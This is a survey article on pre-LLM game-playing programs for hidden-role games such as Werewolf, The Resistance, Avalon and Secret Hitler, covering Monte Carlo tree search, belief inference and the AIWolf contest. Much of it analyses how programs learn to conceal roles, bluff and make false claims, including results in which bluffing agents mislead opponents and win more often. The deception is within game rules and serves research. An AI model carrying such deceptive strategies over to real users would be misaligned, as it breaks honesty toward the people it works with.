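# AI agents for hidden-role games before large language models

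## The games, and what it means to deceive without speaking

A hidden-role game is a party or board game in which players draw secret roles that put them on one of two teams, and most players have to work out during play who is on which team. The best known are Werewolf, also known as Mafia, and The Resistance, whose most popular version is Avalon. The smaller team, called the informed minority, knows from the start who everyone is. The larger team, the uninformed majority, consists mostly of players who know only their own role. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which gave these games their first general mathematical treatment, adds the condition that whatever one team gains, the other loses.

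The minority usually wins by going unrecognised, so the games reward deception. From the early 2010s, researchers wrote programs to play them, but these programs could not hold a conversation until large language models (the systems behind today's chatbots) arrived. Programs for Werewolf exchanged messages in a small formal language, and those for The Resistance mostly sent no messages. How much a silent program can deceive the other players depends on what the rules let them see.

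### Werewolf

In Werewolf, werewolves in human form have moved into a village. Each night the werewolves, who know one another, choose a victim, who leaves the game. Each day the survivors talk and then vote, and the player with the most votes also leaves. The villagers win if they vote out every werewolf. The werewolves win once there are at least as many of them as humans, because the humans can then no longer outvote them. Mafia has the same structure, with mafiosi instead of werewolves.

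A few players have special roles. The seer picks one player each night and learns whether that player is a human or a werewolf. Larger games add a medium, who learns whether the player just voted out was a werewolf, and a bodyguard, who protects one player each night from attack. The possessed player is a human who wins if the werewolves win, and a seer who checks this player sees "human". The possessed player has no special ability and starts with only a villager's knowledge, and the werewolves do not know who it is. The werewolves' side therefore has an uninformed member, which The Resistance does not have.

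AIWolf (2023), which runs a competition for Werewolf programs, defines two game sizes. The fifteen-player game has eight villagers, a seer, a medium, a bodyguard, three werewolves and one possessed player. The five-player game has two villagers, a seer, a werewolf and a possessed player. Nobody learns the role of a player who leaves, so in the larger game an ordinary villager may not know whether the previous day's vote eliminated a werewolf.

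The small game is short, since one vote and one night attack reduce five players to three. If the game is still going and the possessed player is among the three, the other two must be the werewolf and one player from the village side, so the wolves' side holds two of the three votes. Hiding is no longer useful at that point, and Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What to Say*, wrote a special rule for this position that makes their agent, when it is the possessed player, openly call on the werewolf to vote with it.

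The seer has the opposite difficulty. It has real knowledge but cannot prove it. A seer who announces a result risks a werewolf attack that night, and any member of the wolves' side can announce a made-up result in the same words.

### The Resistance and Avalon

The Resistance has no player elimination and no night phase. In a five-player game, three players belong to the Resistance and two are spies, who know each other's identities. The game lasts up to five rounds, each with a mission. One player proposes a team of two in the first and third rounds, or three in the others. All five players then vote on the proposal openly and simultaneously. If a majority approves, the mission goes ahead; if not, the next player proposes a team.

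The members of an approved team each play a card in secret. Resistance members must play success, but spies may play success or sabotage. A single sabotage card makes the mission fail. Everyone then learns how many sabotage cards were played, but not who played them. The Resistance wins after three successful missions, and the spies win after three failed ones.

Published versions of the rules differ on what happens when players keep voting proposals down. In *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (2019), Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, who built an Avalon program called DeepRole, use a rule under which the spies win after five rejections in one round. Carminati and colleagues let the fifth proposal go through without a vote. Whitehouse does the same in a doctoral thesis, *Monte Carlo Tree Search for games with Hidden Information and Uncertainty* (2014), which used The Resistance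 as a test of bluffing.

Avalon, which Don Eskridge published in 2012, adds two roles: Merlin, a member of the Resistance who knows who the spies are, and the Assassin, who is one of the spies. If the Resistance wins three missions, the Assassin gets one guess at Merlin's identity, and the spies win if the guess is correct. Merlin therefore has to steer the votes without seeming to know anything, which gives the Resistance something to hide as well, whereas in the original game only the spies did.

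Whitehouse points out that spies lose if everyone has identified them. The three Resistance members hold a majority of the votes, so they can keep both spies off every mission. The spies' strength depends entirely on the other players' uncertainty, and readers need a way to measure that uncertainty to follow the programs.

### Beliefs, and how a move changes them

A role assignment specifies every player's role. Five-player Resistance has ten, one for each possible pair of spies. Five-player Avalon has sixty, because for each pair of spies, any of the three other players could be Merlin and either spy could be the Assassin.

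Every player can rule out some of the sixty at the start. An ordinary Resistance member knows only that she is not a spy and not Merlin, which leaves 24. A spy is left with three, which differ only in who is Merlin, and Merlin is left with two, which differ only in which spy is the Assassin. Game states that a player cannot tell apart from what she has seen form an information set. The number of information sets grows as the game goes on, because proposals, votes and mission results add to the different things a player might have seen. Serrino and colleagues put the number in five-player Avalon at 10^56 or more, compared with about 10^47 positions in chess.

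Some role assignments within an information set are more likely than others. A belief is a probability distribution over them, meaning that it gives each assignment a probability and the probabilities add up to one. Some evidence rules out assignments entirely. If two players go on a mission and two sabotage cards come back, both are spies, so every assignment in which either is innocent now has probability zero. Most evidence, such as a vote against a team or a successful mission, is compatible with many assignments but fits some better than others.

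Bayes' rule is the recipe for handling such evidence. Take each role assignment in turn. Multiply the probability it had before by the chance that the players would have acted as they did if that role assignment were the true one. Then rescale the results so that they add up to one again. In symbols, for a possible state *s* and an observed action *a*:

P(*s* | *a*) = P(*a* | *s*) × P(*s*) / P(*a*)

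The difficult term is P(*a* | *s*), the probability that a player in a given role would take a given action. Whitehouse notes that the opponent's way of playing is unknown in practice, so a program has to use some model of the opponent instead. An observer can do all the arithmetic correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion because these spies don't behave as she expected spies to. Spies can therefore deceive her through their actions, without speaking.

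### Concealment, bluffs and false claims

Several different things go under the name of deception in these games, and the experiments make more sense if one keeps them apart.

Concealment means avoiding identification by acting as an innocent player would. For example, a spy conceals their role when they vote against a suspicious-looking team because a Resistance member in that seat would do the same. This often requires no sacrifice. A player can also conceal their role by doing less, but Tanaka and colleagues observe that in Werewolf the other players treat silence as evidence too, so a wolf who stays quiet to avoid contradictions may draw suspicion for not helping.

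A bluff is a move that gives up something now in order to mislead others about one's role. The standard example is a spy on a mission who plays success, which gives the Resistance one of the three missions it needs. Merlin can also bluff, by voting down a team that Merlin knows to be free of spies. Whitehouse uses the word more widely, for any move that suggests a different information set from the one the player is in, such as a large bet on a weak hand in poker. The narrower sense has an advantage for studying programs, because when a player gives something up, some gain must explain the move, and a researcher can look for that gain.

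Whether a move is concealment or bluffing depends on how much it hurts the player's chances of winning, which is sometimes hard to determine. A spy who plays success appears to give away a point. But Carminati and colleagues argue, in a proof sketch for five-player Avalon, that the value of the game does not change if both two-player missions succeed automatically. Their result assumes that players can send private messages and that both sides play as well as possible. Under those conditions, a spy who lets a two-player mission succeed loses nothing, so the move is only concealment. Against weaker opponents, the lost point may well matter.

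A false claim is a message whose stated content the sender knows to be untrue. Making one requires a language, though a very small one is enough. The typical case in Werewolf is a player who "comes out" as the seer (publicly claims the role) without being the seer. *Enhancing Dialogue Generation in Werewolf Game Through Situation Analysis and Persuasion Strategies* (Qi and Inaba, 2024) gives an example from a five-player game in which two players claim to be the seer, one reporting that player 5 is a werewolf and the other that player 5 is human. The game has one seer, so at least one of them is lying, and the liar is most likely the werewolf or the possessed player. The possessed player is well suited to making this false claim because a real seer's check will not identify them as a werewolf. In games with more than one werewolf, the AIWolf rules give the werewolves a private channel, open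 from the first day, where they can agree on who will claim which role.

Economists call messages of this kind cheap talk. A player can send them without giving anything up or committing to anything, so a listener has no reason to believe them beyond what she already thinks of the speaker. Anyone with the game record can later identify a false message by comparing it with the sender's role. Concealment and bluffing can't be identified this way, because an honest player could have made the same move.

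### When a wordless move counts as deceptive

A mission card is neither true nor false. If a program plays one and the other players draw the wrong conclusion, the claim that the program deceived them can mean two things.

On the functional reading, a move is deceptive if it benefits the player because it shifts the others' beliefs towards a false role assignment. Suppose a spy plays success on the first mission and goes on to win. The test is how the spy would have done if the others had ignored that mission's result. If the move would then have only wasted a point, its value came from the others' mistake and it was deceptive, but if it would have been just as good, it was not deceptive. Applying this test requires the rules, the payoffs and some account of how the other players form their beliefs, but no view about what went on inside the program.

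The stricter reading requires intent. The program must have chosen the move in order to create the false belief, so it must somehow represent what the others believe and how the move would change that. People normally mean this when they accuse each other of deception, and Serrino and colleagues also refer to intent when they introduce the problem, writing of an adversary with "superior knowledge and the intention to deceive". But that phrase describes the situation a player may face and does not settle what any particular program computes.

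Programs fall at different points between the two readings. A spy program with a single hand-written rule, to always play success on the first mission, deceives in the functional sense if the trick works, but any intent was the programmer's. Whitehouse's search programs are a harder case. His basic version searches only games in which the program has its actual role. This in effect assumes that opponents know that role, so the search finds no benefit in bluffing. Later versions also search games in which the program has some other role, as its opponents must. Some of these versions have no instruction to bluff, and Whitehouse describes any bluffing they do as an emergent property of the search. Another has a special step for picking a plausible bluff from among the good moves. Both kinds model what opponents do not know and can choose a move because of how uninformed opponents would respond,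 which is part of what the strict reading requires. Whether it is enough depends on what "intend" is taken to mean, which win rates cannot settle.

A program that plays at random will also sometimes mislead another player by accident, for example by letting a mission pass. It seems wrong to call this deception, even in the functional sense, unless a programmer, a search or a training process kept the move because it helped the program win. If that condition is met, experiments can establish functional deception by comparing win rates and beliefs, but claims about intent need separate evidence about how the program chose the move.

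### A mission that succeeds

A move can mislead without words. In a five-player game of The Resistance, for example, player 3 is innocent and sees players 1 and 2 go on the first mission, which succeeds. Player 3 must now judge how likely player 1 is to be a spy.

Before the mission, there were six possible pairs of spies among the other four players, all equally likely if we ignore anything the proposal and the vote revealed. Player 1 belongs to three of the six, so the probability that player 1 was a spy was 0.5. The calculation below assumes that player 3 expects a spy on a mission to sabotage it half the time, with each spy deciding independently.

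| Possible spies | Chance of no sabotage | Probability of each pair before | Probability of each pair after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.077 |
| 1 and 4, 1 and 5, 2 and 4, 2 and 5 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.154 |
| 4 and 5 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.308 |

The probabilities of the three pairs that include player 1 add up to about 0.385, which is the probability that player 1 is a spy. Suspicion has moved to players 4 and 5, who did nothing and now each have a probability of about 0.615. If the spies are players 1 and 4, player 1's success card has made the true pair slightly less likely and nearly doubled the probability of a false one, which is the shift that the functional reading describes.

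A single sabotage card, with the same expectations, would instead have raised suspicion of player 1 to 0.6. The choice of card therefore changes how suspicious player 1 looks by more than 0.2, and a spy has to weigh that against the value of a failed mission.

The size of the effect depends on what player 3 expects. If player 3 is sure that spies always sabotage, a successful mission clears players 1 and 2 completely, and the probability falls to 0. If player 3 thinks spies never sabotage this early, the result carries no information and the probability stays at 0.5. In between, writing *q* for the chance that a spy holds back, the probability that player 1 is a spy after a success is

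(*q*² + 2*q*) / (*q*² + 4*q* + 1)

This is 0.27 when the expected sabotage rate is three in four and 0.15 when it is nine in ten, so a player gains more by holding back when the others expect sabotage more often.

A spy therefore cannot rely on this trick for ever. If spies regularly let the first mission pass, attentive opponents will come to expect it and stop treating a clean result as evidence of innocence. If spies then go back to sabotaging, a clean result becomes convincing again, which makes holding back worthwhile, so a good player has to mix the two.

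Because spies mix their actions, this kind of deception works even when the observer knows their habits exactly. Suppose spies sabotage half the time and player 3 knows it. Then 0.385 is the correct belief, and player 1 will turn out to be a spy in about 38 per cent of such cases. When player 1 is a spy, player 3 has made no error but still suspects player 1 less than before the mission, which helps the spy.

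### Why these games, after poker and Go

By the mid-2010s, programs had beaten the best human players at chess and Go, and researchers had essentially solved a two-player form of poker. *Development of Game AI by using Collective Intelligence* (Toriumi, Inaba and colleagues, 2016) proposed Werewolf as the next standard problem after chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. The University of Tsukuba's *AIWolf Project* page gives a reason: social games have simple rules, and the outcome depends on interactions between the players, who have to convince one another, lie and build trust. It adds that even a very good player cannot beat the odds if the others play mostly at random.

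Hidden information was already familiar from poker, where the deal is the only secret and every later action is public. But in The Resistance, players create a new secret with each mission card they play, and the rest of the table must work out from the number of sabotages who might have played them. In Werewolf, the werewolves also have every reason to copy whatever behaviour comes to mark out a loyal villager, so no sign of innocence stays reliable for long.

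Serrino and colleagues think the main novelty is cooperation. Two-player poker gives a player nobody to cooperate with. Programs had learned to coordinate in team video games such as Dota, but there the teams were known from the start. A Resistance member needs allies to win even one vote, and has to look for them among four other players, two of whom are spies.

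## Tree-search players that learned to bluff, 2012 to 2020

By 2012, Monte Carlo tree search, which picks moves by simulating large numbers of games, had greatly improved computer Go. It needs little more than the rules of a game. *Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse, 2012) adapted the method to games with hidden information, and in 2014 Whitehouse applied the adapted search to The Resistance. Without further changes, it played the spy very badly against attentive opponents because of how it handles the player's own secret role.

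### Choosing moves by simulation

The program builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are possible moves. It begins with an almost empty tree and repeats the same routine thousands of times. Starting at the root, it chooses a move at each position until it reaches a position with an untried move, and it adds that move to the tree. From there it plays random moves until the game ends. Then it records the result at every position it passed through. When it reaches its limit on time or simulated games, it plays the move it tried most often at the root.

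On the way down, the program has to divide its attention between moves that have done well and moves it knows little about. A common rule gives every move a score and follows the highest:

score = *r*/*n* + *k* √(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of times the program has tried the move, *r* is the total reward from those tries, *N* is the number of visits to the position, and *k* is a constant, which Cowling and colleagues set to 0.7. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and one move has won 30 of 60 simulated games while another has won 4 of 10. Their scores are about 0.69 and 0.86, so the program tries the weaker-looking move next, because ten games are little evidence of how good it is.

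The program uses the same rule for its opponents' moves, but with their rewards instead of its own, so the tree also models what they would do.

### Guessing what is hidden

When part of the position is hidden, the program lacks the full position it needs at the root of its search tree. In an older remedy called determinization, the program guesses the hidden facts, searches the resulting game as though everyone could see everything, repeats this for many guesses and combines the results. The bridge program GIB reached the level of human experts this way, and *Mixture of Public and Private Distributions in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) still describes determinization as the state of the art for bridge and the card game Skat.

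Determinization has a well-known flaw. Suppose a player can either take a small sure gain or guess which of two equally likely situations she is in, winning a point if she is right and losing one if she is wrong. The guess is worth nothing on average, so she should take the sure gain. But a program that determinizes has the answer in each imagined game, so it guesses correctly every time and values the guess at a full point. Researchers call this error strategy fusion. Russell and Norvig, in a textbook passage quoted by Cowling and colleagues, call the approach "averaging over clairvoyance" and note that such a program will never make a move to gather information or to hide it.

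Information set Monte Carlo tree search, or ISMCTS, grows one tree in which each position stands for an information set. Every pass through the tree still starts with a determinization, which settles what moves are legal and who wins at the end, but the results of all the passes go into the same tree. In the guessing example, one branch collects results from both situations, showing that the guess wins half the time and loses half the time. The score formula is also corrected slightly so that *N* counts only the visits on which the move was legal, since otherwise the search would spend far too much time on moves that are rarely available.

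ISMCTS needs a further change to handle moves that other players can't fully see, such as mission cards in The Resistance. If the program keeps only its own tree, an opponent's success card and sabotage card get separate branches, and the program plans different replies to moves it could not have told apart. The multi-observer version therefore keeps a tree for each player, with branches only for what that player can observe, and walks down all the trees together.

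Cowling and colleagues left inference out of their program and treated every determinization as equally likely, because players in the three games they tested seldom learn much about hidden facts from each other's moves. In The Resistance, those moves are almost players' only source of information about hidden facts.

### Why the plain search could not bluff

Plain ISMCTS searches as if the opponents already knew the player's role, because every determinization must be consistent with the player's own information, including that role. Over thousands of simulated games, the opponents in a spy's tree get better at beating a spy in that seat, and they still treat it as a known spy after it plays success on a mission. The search therefore counts the lost point but no benefit from hiding the spy's role.

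Whitehouse calls this a worst-case assumption that does little harm in some games. In the card game Spades, for example, a long run of unbeatable cards wins every trick whatever the opponents know. But the assumption did harm in another of his test games, a four-in-a-row game on a four-by-four board in which neither player sees the other's pieces. When ISMCTS had more than about a second and a half per move, it became weaker relative to ordinary determinization. It then searched enough of the game to wrongly evaluate every move as losing, so it played at random. ISMCTS can make the same mistake when playing a spy, because Resistance members who know both spies can always win.

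The review *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) reports the same criticism, that ISMCTS leaks hidden information by keeping its simulated games consistent with what the player privately knows. According to Whitehouse, having the program guess its own role at random, as it does for the other players' roles, is not enough to fix this, because the search then plans as if the player were going to forget its role after the current move.

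His thesis makes three additions that together avoid the problem. Cowling, Whitehouse and Powley also published them in a 2015 conference paper, *Emergent bluffing and inference with Monte Carlo Tree Search*.

### A tree for each role, and beliefs from visit counts

The simplest addition is to give each player a separate tree for each role they might hold. Sabotage is a good move for a spy but illegal for a Resistance member, so a single tree per player would mix two quite different ways of playing. When a determinization makes player 2 a spy, the program uses and updates player 2's spy tree. Separate trees slow learning, since each simulated game updates only some of them, but they give a better model of each opponent.

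That model makes inference possible, because it supplies the difficult term in Bayes' rule: the trees already contain an estimate of how players in each role behave. While searching, the program counts how often it passed through each move under each determinization. When an opponent then actually makes one of those moves, the program looks up the counts. If most of its visits to "player 1 approves this team" came in simulated games where player 1 was a spy, the approval is evidence that player 1 is a spy. The belief φ in each determinization *d* changes as follows:

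new φ(*d*) = (1 − *w*) φ(*d*) + *w* × *c*(*d*) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of times the search visited the move, *c*(*d*) is the number of those visits that used determinization *d*, and *w* is *n* divided by the total number of iterations (passes through the tree). For example, suppose player 3 assigns a probability of 0.167 to players 1 and 4 being the spies. Its search ran 20,000 iterations, of which 8,000 passed through the vote that player 1 has just cast, and 2,000 of those 8,000 used the determinization in which players 1 and 4 are the spies. Then *w* is 0.4, *c*(*d*)/*n* is 0.25, and the belief rises to 0.2.

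Before applying this formula, the program removes any assignments that the new evidence has ruled out entirely.

Whitehouse included the weight *w* so that moves the search rarely visited, and therefore had little data on, would not change the belief too much. The weight also makes the belief change least after the most unexpected moves, although a surprising vote is sometimes the most informative kind. The larger limitation is that the method assumes other players choose their moves roughly as the program's own search would.

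### Searching games in which the spy is innocent

The remaining addition is self-determinization, in which the program simulates games where it holds a role it does not have, because its opponents have to allow for that possibility.

For this purpose, the program also tracks what an outsider who sees nobody's role would believe. In five-player Resistance, this belief starts with all ten possible pairs of spies equally likely. The program draws role assignments from this belief and simulates games with them. When a draw makes the program innocent, the result updates the opponents' trees but not the tree the program uses to choose its real move. The simulated opponents therefore have to respond to a successful mission without knowing whether a spy was on it, and a spy can gain from their uncertainty.

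The budget is difficult to divide between two kinds of simulated game. Games in which the spy is innocent improve the model of the opponents but don't directly show what the spy should do. Games with the true roles do show this, but they also let the simulated opponents learn who the spy is. Whitehouse tried four ways of handling this problem.

None of the three players is instructed to bluff. The pure player draws every simulated game from the outsider's belief. At the start, only one game in ten has the true pair of spies, so only a tenth of the search goes into the spy's own tree. The split player starts the same way, then runs another search with only the true roles. It keeps all its trees, which lets some of the secret leak into the opponents' trees during the later search. The two-step player avoids this leak because it stops updating the opponents' trees once the true-role search begins.

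The bluffing player searches as the split player does but chooses its final move differently. It starts from *m\**, the move that the search with the true roles tried most often. It then considers every move *m* for which

μ(*m\**) − μ(*m*) < min(σ(*m\**), σ(*m*))

where μ is a move's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of its reward. From these it plays the one with the most visits across all its trees, including those in which it is innocent. When a spy has to play a mission card, for instance, every tree in which it is innocent adds visits to success, because a Resistance member has no other legal card.

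The test for choosing a bluff is lenient, although Whitehouse describes the chosen move as a bluff that is "not significantly worse than the best non-bluff". If a simulated game scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the best move wins 40 per cent of its games, any move that wins more than 10 per cent passes. The choice therefore depends heavily on visit counts, and the program often accepts a move that its own search rates as clearly worse.

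### What happened in The Resistance

Whitehouse ran 1,000 five-player games for each pairing of methods, 100 for each of the ten possible pairs of spies. Both spies used one method and all three Resistance members used another. The Resistance members and the plain spies had 20,000 iterations per decision, and the self-determinizing spies had 40,000.

| Spies' method | Resistance uses inference? | Games won by the spies |
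|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 71.7% |
| Plain | Yes | 5.3% |
| Pure | Yes | 10.2% |
| Split | Yes | 11.9% |
| Two-step | Yes | 9.0% |
| Bluffing | Yes | 37.0% |

Inference cut the plain spies' wins from most games to about one in nineteen. The pure, split and two-step players won about twice as often, with no significant difference between them. The bluffing player recovered roughly half of the spies' lost win rate.

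Some of these gains could have come from the larger budget, which can be checked against another of Whitehouse's experiments. He gave the split player 40,000 iterations and varied how many went to self-determinization. With none, it was a plain player with double the budget, and it won 7.2 per cent. With between 15,000 and 35,000, it won 13 to 14 per cent. Extra computation therefore accounts for a small part of the improvement and is far too little to explain the 37 per cent.

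A more serious limitation is that all the players in these games were versions of the same search. The Resistance members inferred roles by assuming that the spies searched the same way they did, which was true in these games. That assumption is unlikely to fit human players, or programs of another design, nearly as well, so the fall from 71.7 to 5.3 per cent probably overstates what inference would achieve against them. Whitehouse's programs already played differently from some groups of human players. They almost always voted down the first four proposals for the first mission, which left the choice to the fifth player, and Resistance members learned a good deal from those early proposals and votes.

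Whitehouse also tracked the probability that Resistance members gave to the true pair of spies over 250 games. Against plain spies, this probability climbed steeply and rarely fell below its starting value. Against bluffing spies, it was typically lower, and it never reached certainty after the first mission, as it would if both spies went on that mission and sabotaged it. Bluffing spies also won many games on the last mission, where plain spies won none. Together with the win rates, these results are good evidence of deception in the functional sense, because the bluffing spies' moves made them harder to identify and they won more often.

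### Bluffing without a rule for it

With enough computation, the explicit rule stopped being an advantage. Whitehouse repeated the contest, this time giving both sides the same budget, from 200 to two million iterations per decision. At very small budgets, the bluffing player was weaker than the plain and split players. Between 5,000 and 200,000 iterations, it was much stronger than either. At the largest budgets, the split player overtook it.

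Whitehouse takes this to suggest that the split player can produce bluffing behaviour without a dedicated mechanism. The result fits that reading, since a rule that accepts inferior moves helps while the search is too shallow to estimate a bluff's value, but hurts once the search is deep enough to do so. However, the only evidence for the split player is its win rates. The belief measurements come from the bluffing player, and Whitehouse doesn't report how often the split player let a mission succeed or otherwise gave something up. It might have been winning through concealment that required no sacrifice.

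A rising win rate may not be a sign of skill. The plain player, which cannot assign any value to bluffing, also improved slowly once it had more than 50,000 iterations. Whitehouse suggests that its search may have rated the game as lost, leaving it to play at random, and random moves reveal little about a player's role.

A player with a million iterations needed about ten seconds per decision and a gigabyte of memory on a desktop computer, which was a lot of computing for the time. Whitehouse thought it might be too much for a commercial game.

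### Scotland Yard and Saboteur

The Resistance suits these methods unusually well because it is short and has only ten possible pairs of spies. Whitehouse tried two larger games to see how well the results would generalize.

In Scotland Yard, a fugitive called Mr X moves around a map in secret while the seekers try to find him. Mr X won 21.8 per cent of games against seekers without inference and 14.3 per cent against seekers with it. Pure and split self-determinization raised the latter figure to 20.2 and 19.2 per cent. The two-step and bluffing players won 14.6 and 14.9 per cent, essentially no improvement, although the bluffing rule had been by far the best in The Resistance. Whitehouse suggests that the rule made Mr X play inferior moves even when the search had found good ones. He adds that hiding in Scotland Yard is a different kind of task, because Mr X wants as many possible locations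 as he can get, and it matters less whether the seekers favour one of them over another.

Saboteur is closer to The Resistance because its players have hidden roles, with some digging for gold and others secretly obstructing them. They also hold hands of cards, which makes the game far larger. One player with inference, playing with four without it, won 54.9 per cent of 1,000 games, with a margin of error of 3.2 points. An evenly matched player would have won half. Surprisingly, players that could see every hidden fact except the roles did no better than players that couldn't. Inference helped so little because the search had too many moves to try and visited each only a few times, which kept *w* small and left the beliefs almost unchanged. Whitehouse did not test self-determinization in Saboteur because the advantage from inference was so small that the effect of countering it would have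 been hard to detect.

### Secret Hitler, 2020

Reinhardt (2020), in *Competing in a Complex Hidden Role Game with Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search*, applied the method to another hidden-role game with cards, the board game Secret Hitler. Its five to ten players are divided into a narrow majority of Liberals and a hidden team of Fascists, one of whom is Hitler. In each round the players vote on a president and a chancellor. The president draws three policy cards, secretly discards one and passes the other two to the chancellor, who plays one of them. The Liberals win by playing five Liberal policies or killing Hitler. The Fascists win by playing six Fascist policies, or by getting Hitler elected chancellor once three are in play.

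The deck makes roles harder to infer. Eleven of its seventeen cards are Fascist, so a president drawing from a full deck gets three Fascist cards about a quarter of the time, and even a Liberal must then pass two of them on.

Reinhardt simulated 10,108 games, filling the seats at random with three kinds of player. The first used ISMCTS with 10,000 determinizations per move. The second was "selfish": it played its own side's policy and discarded the other side's whenever it could, and otherwise acted at random. The third always acted at random.

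| Player | All games | As a Liberal | As a Fascist | As Hitler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISMCTS | 47.1% | 28.7% | 77.3% | 69.7% |
| Selfish rule | 47.7% | 28.6% | 75.4% | 77.6% |
| Random | 41.7% | 23.1% | 69.5% | 71.2% |

The search took up to 20 seconds a move but did no better overall, within the margin of error, than a rule that takes almost no time. Both beat random play. Simple strategies also seemed to beat complex ones in an earlier tournament of Resistance programs, held at a 2012 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, according to the seminar's report, which Chuchro (2022) cites in *Training an Assassin AI for The Resistance*. The tournament ran each entry through up to 10,000 matches.

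Reinhardt's result is weak evidence against the methods in Whitehouse's thesis, because Reinhardt used almost none of them. The program used the single-observer version from 2012, which builds one tree from one player's point of view. It discarded role assignments that the rules had made impossible, but it inferred nothing from how the other players acted and never simulated games in which it held another role. Reinhardt suggests trying the multi-observer and many-tree versions next.

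The opponents matter as much. No player in the experiment studied anyone's past moves, so bluffing was pointless and a Fascist could play every available Fascist card without arousing suspicion. Reinhardt expects the selfish rule to do worse against people for this reason. The closest match in Whitehouse's results is the pairing of plain spies, which could not bluff, with opponents that made no inferences. The spies won 71.7 per cent of those games. Random players also filled many seats in Secret Hitler, and their blunders as teammates or opponents would have narrowed any difference in skill.

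The search did worst as Hitler, well behind the selfish rule. Reinhardt guessed, but did not test, that it avoided playing Fascist policies because some of them give the president the power to execute a player. Plain ISMCTS would tend to exaggerate that danger because, when the program plays Hitler, it is Hitler in every simulated game, so the simulated Liberals learn to execute it.

Reinhardt warns against reading intent into single moves and describes a game that shows why. The ISMCTS player that was Hitler became president, drew two Fascist cards and a Liberal one, and discarded a Fascist card. The chancellor, a fellow Fascist, then played the remaining Fascist card. A human observer might conclude that Hitler was testing the chancellor's loyalty or hiding behind a Liberal-looking choice. But the search did not simulate opponents who were unsure whether the player was Hitler, so it could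 not have valued the discard as a way of keeping them unsure.

ISMCTS also served as a benchmark for other programs, including DeepRole, which played against it in Avalon. Like the programs in Whitehouse's and Reinhardt's experiments, DeepRole sent no messages. Reinhardt thought future programs might be able to form open alliances and bluff at a higher level by joining an online game's chat.

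## The AIWolf competition and its formal language, from 2014

AIWolf, a Japanese research project, has run contests between Werewolf programs since 2014. The programs use the project's formal language to claim roles, accuse one another and lie.

### A standard problem on the model of RoboCup

The AIWolf project began in 2013, according to *Japanese chatbots impersonate werewolves* (Fong, 2017). Its six founders presented it to Japanese game researchers the next year in *人狼人工知能プロジェクトの概要と展望* (Toriumi, Inaba and colleagues, 2014). The founders were Fujio Toriumi of the University of Tokyo, Michimasa Inaba of Hiroshima City University, Hirotaka Osawa of the University of Tsukuba, Daisuke Katagami of Tokyo Polytechnic University, Kosuke Shinoda of the University of Electro-Communications and Hitoshi Matsubara of Future University Hakodate.

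Shinoda, Toriumi and colleagues wanted Werewolf to become a standard problem, meaning a shared task on which researchers can compare their methods. Their 2014 paper, *"Are you a Werewolf?" becomes a Standard Problem for General Artificial Intelligence*, lists chess, the prisoner's dilemma and the robot football tournament RoboCup as earlier examples. Each gave researchers one large goal and a common framework for testing their ideas.

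Shinoda and colleagues argue for Werewolf because it calls for many abilities. A program playing other programs needs memory, planning, reasoning, communication and some model of what others think of it. A robot playing people face to face would also need perception and movement. They acknowledge that Werewolf is a closed world and doesn't test how a system copes with an open one, but respond that an agent people enjoy playing with could not confine itself to the game.

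The argument is stronger for games with people than for games between programs. People use all these abilities when they play, so an opponent needs them too, but a program competing against other programs needs only the abilities that those programs make necessary. Shinoda and colleagues acknowledge that programs can get through a game to some extent without conversation.

### From a developers' conference to an international contest

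The organisers opened their game server to the public in 2014 and planned a first contest for about March 2015, according to *Development of AI Wolf Server* (Toriumi, Kajiwara and colleagues, 2014). They hoped to attract researchers from many fields and learn from the variety of programs submitted. Small contests began in 2014 at the University of Electro-Communications. The main contest took place each summer at CEDEC, a Japanese conference for video-game developers. The third CEDEC contest, in 2017, had a grand prize of 100,000 yen, then about $900, according to Fong.

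The first contest for an international audience was a 2019 league of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, which ran alongside the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI. Most leagues in that competition involve bargaining over goods or contracts. Werewolf qualified because a player has to find out who shares her interests and then get enough of them to vote the same way.

Claus Aranha of the University of Tsukuba, who organised the league, told Divekar (2019), in *#IJCAI2019 mini-interviews*, that 90 teams had registered, 70 had submitted an agent and 15 had reached the final. *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2020) gives 94 registrations, 74 agents and 15 finalists. It also records that the organisers disqualified 43 of the 74 agents for bugs, and later two of the finalists as well.

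All 15 finalists came from Japanese institutions. Aydoğan and colleagues blame this partly on poor English translations of the reference material. Many of the disqualified teams had uploaded only one version of their agent, which suggests they never used the feedback from the test server.

The contests were later held at other international venues, including the IEEE Conference on Games. Fifty teams entered the formal-language category of the fourth international contest, according to Nagoya City University's *Werewolf Intelligence Agent Developed by Mr. Tatsuya Ishikawa Won Excellent Results*. The fifth contest, in 2023, added a division for tools such as game viewers and programming libraries, which participants and organisers judged by vote.

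### How a game runs

A central server acts as the moderator. It sends each agent the information that its role allows it to have, together with a request, and the agent answers with a sentence or the name of a player. Besides talking and voting, some roles have decisions of their own:

| Role | Five-player game | Fifteen-player game | Further decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | 2 | 8 | None |
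| Seer | 1 | 1 | Whom to check |
| Medium | 0 | 1 | None |
| Bodyguard | 0 | 1 | Whom to protect |
| Werewolf | 1 | 3 | Whom to attack, and what to tell the other werewolves |
| Possessed | 1 | 1 | None |

On the opening day of a game, nobody talks in public, votes or attacks. The seer makes a first check that day, so it has a result to report when public discussion starts.

From the next day on, players talk in turns. In each turn, every player may send one message to everybody, in a random order set by the server, and sees only what others have sent so far. Under the 2023 rules of AIWolf, a player has ten messages a day, not counting "Skip", used to pass for one turn, and "Over", used to finish for the day. The talking ends when everyone has sent "Over", when everyone has skipped three times in a row, or after 20 turns.

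Because the speaking order is random, a werewolf that plans to claim to be the seer may have to speak before the real seer, and must then decide whether to lie without knowing if anyone will contradict it.

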